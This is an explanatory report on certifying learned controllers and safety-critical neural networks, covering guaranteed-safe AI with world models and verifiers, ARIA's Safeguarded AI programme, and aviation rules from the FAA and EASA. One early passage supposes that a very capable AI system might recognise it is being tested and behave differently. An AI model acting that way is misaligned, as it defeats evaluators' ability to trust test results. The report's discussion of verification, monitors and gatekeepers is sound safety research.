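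Either project could test directly whether explanations help. Developers would build one version of the detector with redundancy and ordinary diagnostics, a second that adds the trust checks, and a third that they also revise after studying explanations of its decisions. All three would be tested on the same few thousand dangerous scenes, chosen by people outside the team. Comparing how many obstacles each version missed would show how much each addition helped.

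## Safeguarded AI: proofs checked against a model of the world

The safe.trAIn project relied on experts to judge how much each safety concern mattered. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that developers supply a mathematical proof that outsiders can check. The paper is mainly about future systems that may be more intelligent than people, but it would hold them to the standard set for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to a programme based on the same idea. David Dalrymple launched the programme and was its first director.

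### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how high that limit may be.

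They don't think testing alone can provide this. A car's test record may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around automated cars, and a very capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

They also argue for modelling the world instead of explaining the network, because people may find it easier to write a readable model of a system's surroundings than a readable version of the system, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They concede that this is an empirical question and that the answer may vary by field.

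For each part, the paper ranks levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked, regardless of how hard it is to achieve.

| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, only assumptions hidden in the training data; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 2: learned causal models, tested against models that scientists have proposed; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law; 5: none needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
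| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' impressions; 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few manageable properties; 4: logic that uses learned concepts; 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: tests, from improvised to partly randomised; 4–5: automated searches for failures | 6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever; 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered | 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

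Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee from the verifier. They think level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a separate program, which may need only a few hundred lines of code, can check the proof. The organisers of VNN-COMP want the same kind of check for neural network verifiers.

### A certificate for a power grid

A power grid is a good test of the idea because its physics is well understood and mistakes have serious consequences. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators lose some of their rotational energy and slow down, and the grid's frequency falls. Suppose a trained network controls a fleet of batteries and has to keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz (Hz). All the numbers that follow are invented.

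The world model is one equation for the frequency *f*:

d*f*/d*t* = 50 × (*u* − *d*) / 2*E*,

where *d* is the shortfall in generation, *u* is the batteries' output (negative when they charge) and *E* is the energy stored in the rotating machines. The model assumes that *E* is at least 150 gigajoules and that the shortfall, or surplus, never exceeds 1.2 gigawatts (GW). It also assumes that the network receives an exact reading every 0.2 seconds and that the batteries follow its command at once, until the next reading.

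The network has to meet three conditions. Its command must always be between −1.5 and 1.5 GW. It must command at least 1.2 GW of discharge when the reading is 49.6 Hz or lower, and at least 1.2 GW of charging when the reading is 50.4 Hz or higher. The frequency then changes by at most (1.5 + 1.2)/6 = 0.45 Hz per second, or 0.09 Hz between readings. The proof has two cases.

1. If the reading is between 49.6 and 50.4 Hz, the frequency stays between 49.51 and 50.49 Hz until the next reading.
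2. If the reading is between 49.5 and 49.6 Hz, the batteries cover the largest possible shortfall, so the frequency cannot fall, and it rises by at most 0.09 Hz. The same argument works in reverse near the upper limit.

The next reading is therefore also within the limits, and the same argument applies to the one after it. As in the closed-loop proofs for aircraft, a network verifier can prove the conditions on the network, even if the network also takes weather forecasts and prices as inputs. The rest of the proof involves only physics.

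However, if the batteries hold 1.2 gigawatt-hours and start half full, they could be empty or full after 24 minutes at 1.5 GW. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest putting a system into operation for a limited period and switching to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the next period. The certificate would then guarantee that, in this model, the frequency stays within its limits for 24 minutes, whatever the sequence of shortfalls and surpluses.

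The certificate would not rule out every failure. If two power stations fail together and the shortfall is 1.8 GW, the guaranteed 1.2 GW leaves 0.6 GW uncovered, and the frequency can leave the band one second after reaching 49.6 Hz. On a windy night, when fewer heavy generators are turning and *E* is half as large, the frequency can drop from 49.61 to 49.43 Hz between two readings. The model uses a single frequency for the whole country and leaves out power lines, so the certificate would still be valid if the batteries overloaded a line. The guarantee would also fail if an attacker falsified the readings.

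Dalrymple and colleagues account for an imperfect model with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. The 24 minutes contain 7,200 steps, so a 99.9% guarantee requires ε to be at most about one in 7.2 million, or at most about one failure of the assumptions every 17 days. At that rate they could still fail about 22 times a year, so a guarantee for a whole year needs far more reliable assumptions. Nobody can prove a value for ε, but a grid operator can estimate it from records of past failures. A certifier would probably accept the proof quickly and spend most of the review on the figures of 1.2 GW and 150 gigajoules.

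Real grids need much larger models. According to *Power System CBFs* (2026), researchers have verified stability and voltage limits for a standard 30-node test grid without simplifying its equations. The paper also describes a learned frequency controller that is stable by construction, on a 39-node test grid. Some of the control methods it reviews give no formal guarantee for the full equations.

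### What ARIA set out to do, and what it does now

ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use advanced AI and human expertise to write the world model and specification, propose ways to control the process, and produce the guarantees. Other AI systems would then be able to act only within those guarantees. The programme had three technical areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to automate the work, and applications.

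ARIA's 2024 call for application projects, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams. More than £8 million was planned for a second phase that would build usable products. Suggested uses included balancing the power grid, railway signals, drug supply chains and clinical trials. ARIA asked for problems that science already understands and that are hard mainly because "there's just a lot of moving parts". The most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using such a system in practice by 2028.

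One of the funded projects, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and dealt with coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the grid. The team writes that grid operators have not adopted learned methods for this because nobody could guarantee their safety.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning area while it was still selecting a team, and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, so he now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated project. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main use. In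 the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives the further reason that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely.

The 2024 call excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. By December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, built in eight-week cycles and attacked by a separate team. Ammann cites HACMS, a good precedent, in which an American military research programme produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA may well get useful results sooner this way. But the change postpones the harder test, a learned controller with a certificate in a physical system, and the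 programme ends in 2027. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

### Tools, controllers and machine-written proofs

ARIA's own output so far is mostly theory and tools still being built. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which together should produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA had marked at least seven of them as closed by September 2026. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who worked on the specification language Vehicle, co-leads one of the 22. In the applications area, a team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA's accounts of the programme describe no verified controller in operation.

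Researchers elsewhere are developing methods for producing such controllers. A short argument by hand was enough in the grid example, but nobody could find one for hundreds of generators that affect each other. Engineers can instead look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. If they cannot write one down, they can train a neural network to act as one and have a verifier check it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using the winner of VNN-COMP for this purpose. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) presents a method for training the controller and its certificate together. Ammann's plan relies heavily on such neural certificates.

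Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports that the company Harmonic announced its AI agent had fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist's account of working with a fleet of AI agents, claims that the agents work fast enough for verification to raise productivity instead of adding work. The specialist warns that this is one person's experience. Verification is still rare in production systems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on such agents.

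Specifications are a bigger problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when language models translate ordinary language into formal statements, the results are usually well formed but often mean something else, so verification built on them risks false assurance. Someone might ask for a proof that the grid's frequency returns to its band within a minute of any power station failing. If the language model also writes the world model and leaves out power station failures, the statement is true in that model because there are no failures to consider, and a proof checker would accept it. Ammann expects people to spend their effort on the specification and the world model, and part of the programme aims to help them find hidden assumptions and missing cases.

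### The dispute over how far proof can reach

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about AI in the real world. Engineers have known this for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of formal proof have mostly dismissed it.

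Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Where prediction is impossible, they want the world model to allow a set of behaviours and the verifier to cover all of them. The grid model does this by limiting consumption without predicting it. This works because the batteries can handle the worst case. It would not work for a system that gives advice, since the worst possible reader could do harm with almost any answer.

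They also reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, though a proof based on a poor model may inspire more confidence than it deserves. A bolder reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires a world predictable enough to model. The Richens–Everitt theorem, which ties robust behaviour to a causal model, lends this some support. But a safety proof has to cover every plan, so the defender needs a much better model than an attacker who needs only one plan that works.

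Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic and commented on a draft of the 2024 paper, objected in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that some proposals require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The strength of this objection depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens. If "certain" refers to a list of sequences, the proof concerns software that compares an order with the list, and such a proof is feasible today. They also imagine a system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. That system would need the biology Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

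Specifications are hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a stand-in for "harm" may work in normal situations and fail once a capable system optimises for it. One of their answers is to specify the whole system instead of the learned part, since a collision can be defined without defining what a pedestrian looks like. But the proof then needs a world model that includes what the cameras see, and nobody could complete that part of the TaxiNet proofs.

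A proof cannot establish physical facts. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. They propose chips that provably reveal tampering and a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. They also propose a trustworthy backup controller, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe. The backup matters because blocking unsafe actions may not be enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a checker blocked most of the unsafe actions of AI agents, but the agents still did not reliably complete their tasks safely.

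Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms but draws different conclusions, because he expects both more powerful adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics within a decade.

The two sides disagree little about narrow controllers. Control engineers routinely write specifications, and a network that controls batteries has few inputs, one output and a textbook model of its surroundings. General-purpose models are harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its research priorities but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct", and a model of everything a chatbot's users might do with its answers would be harder still to build. In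 the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author, nevertheless argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. His evidence is a tool that extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network, rewrote it as ordinary code and proved it correct for all numbers. He calls it a toy example, and the proof relies on addition having a complete specification.

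The approach does let developers use a general model without proving anything about it, because the verifier can check each output, such as a program or a schedule. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks a developer who offered only that would lose to competitors with generally capable AI. For tasks with a formal specification, though, checking each output is workable. A grid operator could let a general model design a new battery controller every day and install only those whose certificates pass the checker, provided the model has no other way to act on the grid.

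## What aviation regulators ask for and have accepted

Aviation authorities ask for measurements, records of how developers trained the network, and arguments that connect both to safety. This evidence is less formal than a machine-checked proof. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have started with components that can do little harm, and neither has a settled method for the highest assurance levels.

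### A cruise-altitude adviser at level D

Collins Aerospace, an American avionics maker, has a Recommended Cruise Level function that suggests the best altitude to the pilots. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The function is at level D because the pilots decide whether to follow its advice.

The FAA has no general rule for neural networks. It used an issue paper, a document in which the agency and an applicant settle how an unusual design can meet the existing regulations. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Collins opened the process with a white paper that offered three kinds of evidence:

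1. a description of the network's structure, its intended use and its operational design domain
2. an account of the training data, including how Collins collected and selected them, and of the training procedure, tools and settings
3. test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out the agreed means of compliance, or how Collins may show that the network satisfies the regulations. It applies to several of the agency's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for types of equipment. An agreed method does not certify a particular product, but it specifies the evidence the FAA will accept. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network even though it is a small part of a larger program. The list of evidence does not include explanations of individual recommendations.

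Cofer works at Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a similar account that Kyle Ford, also of Collins, gave at a 2025 industry panel. Ford said the function offered nothing new to pilots and that Collins chose it to test the certification path, which took more than a year of work with the FAA.

Collins chose a very easy case, because the algorithm that the network replaces can supply the right answer for any flight, as the table does for ACAS Xu. Developers can therefore generate as many test cases as they like and check every one automatically.

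### A traffic detector that aims for level C

There is no such algorithm to compare PilotEye with. It uses a neural network to spot other aircraft in camera images and alert the pilot to them. Avidyne (2021), an American avionics manufacturer, announced it as a joint product with Daedalean, a Zürich company that builds learned vision systems for aircraft. The partners want it certified at level C, the level for systems whose failure would have major effects.

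*Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* (Warwick, 2024) reported that Daedalean expected a certificate for PilotEye by the end of 2024 or early 2025, which would have made it the first certified cockpit equipment to include machine learning. That date has passed, and neither company appears to have announced a certificate. Vertical (2025) was still writing about Daedalean's "push to certify" its avionics. Destinus, a European maker of civil and military flight technology, has since bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (ASDNews, 2026) reports that Daedalean will keep working on civil aviation, including pilot assistance.

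Daedalean argues that certification should rest on measured generalisation, meaning a network's performance on inputs it has never seen, rather than on explanation. The company tested this approach in a research project with the FAA on a network that finds runways, meant as a backup for satellite navigation in small aircraft. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the performance guarantees depend on data requirements, evidence of generalisation and detection of inputs unlike the training data. In flight tests, the system recognised both runways from its training data and new ones.

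The argument for this view is that a certifier needs to know how often PilotEye will miss an aircraft. Testing it on enough new pictures provides that number, whereas a heat map that highlights the aircraft in one picture does not. But Fremont's team could have tested TaxiNet on any number of morning pictures without learning that afternoon shadows caused it to make errors. An explanation might have pointed to the shadows, and the engineers would then have known which pictures to collect.

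### How many test cases a guarantee needs

Suppose a network gets a share *Ê* of its test cases wrong, and would get a share *E* wrong over everything it will meet in use. If the *n* test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as real use, a result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two can be:

P(|*Ê* − *E*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

To keep the chance of a difference of ε or more below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for *n*:

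*n* = ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

A difference of 0.001 with 99.9% confidence requires about 3.8 million test cases. Both ε and δ are 0.001, so the number of cases is the natural logarithm of 2,000, about 7.6, divided by 0.000002.

| Largest difference between test error and true error | Cases for 99% confidence | Cases for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 265 | 380 |
| 0.01 | 26,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 million | 3.8 million |
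| 0.0001 | 265 million | 380 million |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra cases, but a tenfold smaller difference requires a hundred times as many. The number of cases is manageable for the cruise-altitude adviser. If the conventional algorithm takes a tenth of a second per flight, one computer can produce 3.8 million answers in under five days.

Collecting data for a traffic detector requires flying. Jon Damush, who now runs the avionics company uAvionix, told the panel that his former company, Iris Automation, flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a similar detector. If a developer set aside that many encounters for testing and counted each as one case, the formula would estimate the error rate to within 1.5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence. Counting each picture separately would give far more cases, but pictures taken a tenth of a second apart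 are nearly identical and so not independent.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more test cases than a good detector needs because it allows for any error rate, including one half. If the true error rate is about 1%, roughly 107,000 independent cases are enough to measure it to within 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. If the detector makes no mistakes in testing, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule shows that about 6,900 cases are enough to establish an error rate below 0.001 at the same confidence.

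The inequality also assumes that developers chose the network before they looked at the test cases. If they try 1,000 versions and keep the one with the best test result, they need about 7.3 million cases for the same guarantee, because one of the 1,000 may have scored well by chance. Training selects from far more versions. One ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, which at 32 bits each can take 2^425,760 combinations of values. By this simple count, developers would need about 148 billion examples to get the same guarantee from the training data.

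Researchers have sharper methods than counting combinations, and EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds. EASA's research project MLEAP investigated practical ways to demonstrate them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically combine extensive tests on varied data with theoretical analysis. The calculation above suggests that most of the evidence will come from the tests on separate data.

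Even a tight bound leaves a certifier with two problems. If a detector examines ten pictures a second, an error rate of 0.001 per picture means 36 errors an hour, so the safety argument depends on how errors in successive pictures are related. The bound also doesn't cover conditions missing from the test data. Daedalean's third element, detecting unfamiliar inputs, addresses this, but the safe.trAIn partners could not yet demonstrate that such detection was reliable for their train.

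### A draft standard for the learned part

Applicants would rather follow a published standard than negotiate each case. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, set up a joint committee to write one for learned components. Its draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. The draft covers the gap between the aircraft-level standards and DO-178C, the software standard, and leaves both unchanged.

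The draft's central concept is the machine learning constituent, the aviation name for a learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, defines it as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". In a traffic detector, the constituent would be the network, the code that shrinks and brightens each picture for it, and the code that merges several detections of the same aircraft. Conventional methods would cover the camera and the cockpit display, which would be outside the constituent.

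This boundary has the same purpose as a contract between the system engineers and the learning specialists. Including the data processing makes sense because a network that performs well on correctly prepared images can fail if the aircraft prepares them differently.

Work on the constituent follows a W-shaped path, made of two V-models side by side. One V covers learning and the other covers building the result into the aircraft. For a traffic detector it would run roughly like this:

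1. The safety assessment of the aircraft sets the assurance level, and engineers write requirements, such as detecting a small aircraft at three kilometres in daylight.
2. Down the learning V, developers collect pictures that cover the intended conditions, divide them into sets for training, validation and testing, and train the network.
3. Up the learning V, they check the data, the data processing and the trained network against the requirements.
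4. Down the implementation V, they turn the network into software or a chip, using DO-178C or its hardware equivalent.
5. Up the implementation V, they check that the installed network still performs as the trained one did, and test it in the complete system.

The fifth step is necessary because developers train networks on large computers and run them on small ones. If the on-board version stores each weight in steps of 1/128 to save memory, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.4141. One change like this is harmless, but thousands together can make the network miss an aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that nobody can check for this by examining individual pieces of software, so the check has to happen after integration.

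*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), the FAA report on the project with Daedalean, describes an early form of this path and maps it to DO-178C.

The draft covers only supervised learning, in which the network learns from examples with known answers, and only offline training, so the weights do not change once the aircraft is in service. It leaves out human factors and information security. Applicants cannot use it if the safety assessment puts the constituent at level A or B, for which the committee has not agreed on guidance.

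EASA has set the same limit for now. It also will not lower a network's assurance level just because it is one part of a larger system. Modular design can still help at these levels, but developers have to show that the other parts would catch the network's errors.

A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but on 27 October 2026 its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Three companion documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due by mid-2027. Until then applicants have to negotiate, through issue papers in the United States and through special conditions and similar documents in Europe.

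### Judging the process or the finished model

EASA and the FAA both take part in the committee, but they want different things from it. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA as working from the top down, issuing general guidance before approvals, and the FAA as working from the bottom up, learning from individual projects.

EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which means planned evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven training process. This applies DO-178C's reliance on good practice to machine learning. Developers document where each picture came from, how they labelled it, which training run produced the final network and why the test data are independent, so that an auditor can trace a fault back to its cause. EASA's second concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed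 third issue, open for comment until 12 August, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present.

The FAA objects that the draft standard puts too much weight on the process and too little on the finished network. This echoes Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about good practice as evidence. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and then measure them. Here they are with invented requirements for a cruise-altitude adviser:

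| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Within 300 feet of the conventional algorithm in 99% of cases |
| Behaviour | Output inside the operational design domain, and outside it | Advice for every permitted weight and temperature, and none beyond them |
| Expected error | Error when the model makes predictions | Average error below 200 feet on new flights |
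| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | With 99.9% confidence, the true error rate is within 0.001 of the test result |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in weight moves the advice by at most 500 feet |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values | Examples for every combination of weight, temperature and wind |

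An assessor can check all of these without looking inside the network. For sensitivity, a verifier like those used on ACAS Xu could supply a proof. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with Collins, found that formal methods can also support several of the European objectives, including those on stability and robustness.

The list suits a network with a handful of numerical inputs much better than one that reads camera images. Engineers can cover every combination of weight, temperature and wind, at least in steps, but they cannot cover every scene a camera might record. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the 2025 panel that proving the training data represent real conditions is hard, though manageable with rigour. His company uses machine learning only for navigation without satellites, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

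The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out the agency's general position. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for "learned" AI, which no longer changes in use. "Learning" AI, which adapts during operation, remains a research topic because nobody can approve each new version. Every update to a learned network needs its own assurance, so an airline could not install an improved version without it.

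The roadmap also proposes starting where failures matter least. The FAA suggests that for small drones, level D may be appropriate even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. Engineers could then gain experience with networks that steer, which they cannot get from an altitude adviser.

### Where explanation fits

EASA makes explainability a separate objective in both its formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, and its concept papers. It distinguishes between developers and certifiers, who need to understand a network well enough to find faults and justify its behaviour, and pilots and air traffic controllers, who need information they can use when making decisions.

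The case for the second kind is strong when users can check the explanation. If a traffic detector draws a box around an aircraft it has found, the pilot can look in that direction and see whether the aircraft is there. The box does not show how the network works, which the pilot does not need to know, and it does not help with aircraft the detector has missed.

The techniques EASA has in mind for developers include heat maps for vision systems and extracting rules from networks. Some heat maps, as described earlier, barely depend on what the network has learned, so an applicant could satisfy this objective with evidence that means little. EASA also allows for networks that nobody can fully explain, but it then expects additional safety measures in other parts of the design to limit any damage.

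For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), Benjamin Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI, explanation and certification from outside the agencies. The experts thought explanations were useful during development, because they can reveal biases and faults in a model. They expected explanations to have limited impact on certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system that current explanation methods do not supply. Fifteen interviews cannot settle the question, but this view is consistent with what the FAA accepted from Collins and how the FDA judged IDx-DR.

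The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent to users and subject to human oversight, among other things. It affects aircraft mainly through aviation law, because the EU has to take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. This is one reason for EASA's current rulemaking, and it probably helps to keep explainability among the things EASA asks for.

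An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). EASA had worried that ED-324 would come too late to support its rules, so the later dates may help if the standard is delayed again.

### An argument for a network at level A

Since neither agency has a method for the highest levels, the FAA has sponsored research into one. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an applicant might argue for the safety of a network whose failure could be catastrophic. Most of the team work at GE Aerospace, and the report is not FAA policy.

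Their imaginary system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown, for example when the pilot is incapacitated. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate network. Like TaxiNet, each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A flight management computer compares the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

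The argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to conventional standards. An applicant has to show that a product has all three:

- Intent: the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product does what its definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

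For ordinary software, innocuity means finding code that traces to no requirement. A network has no identifiable parts of this kind, so Paul and colleagues instead require developers to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to cover each one with a requirement on either the network or the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete, no unneeded part of the network can do harm. Paul and colleagues concede that nobody can prove mathematically that such a list is complete for a system operating in the real world.

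They also change what counts as a failure. A network that gives a wrong estimate for a picture unlike its training data is behaving normally for a network, and its developers may have made no mistake. The team still treats any output that could endanger the aircraft as a failure condition, so the system around the network has to handle it. That is why the system has three cameras and why the flight computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

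Under this invented requirement, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 60 metres before the alarm sounded if the computer ran ten cycles a second. More seriously, the alarm would not sound if both networks made the same mistake, because they would still agree.

The report's data show how that could happen. The team used a small existing network, trained on simulated pictures from a camera on the right wing, and variants of it for different conditions. The table gives the average squared error on new pictures, summed over distance and heading, so lower is better.

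| Training pictures | Tested in the afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all conditions has the lowest error of the five at night, but that error is still four to six times as high as in daylight. Three copies trained this way would all perform worst on the same dark runway. The team's requirement to train on more varied pictures covers only "all known" variations, and they do not discuss the quality of that requirement.

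Their method imposes useful discipline. The people who develop the network and those who qualify it must not see each other's data, so that neither activity can bias the other. Each premise in the argument needs its own evidence, although the report supplies only the argument's structure. The team would also put image preparation outside the network's boundary, where conventional standards apply, whereas ED-324 places it inside the constituent. Either choice can work, but an applicant who follows one document for part of an aircraft and the other for the rest could end up with nobody responsible for this step.

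Paul and colleagues end with questions they could not answer. One is whether their arguments could include some explanation of how a network is designed, so the FAA's researchers have not dismissed explainability. Another is how to estimate the probability that a network will fail, as engineers do for ordinary sensors. An assessor needs that estimate to tell whether three cameras are enough.
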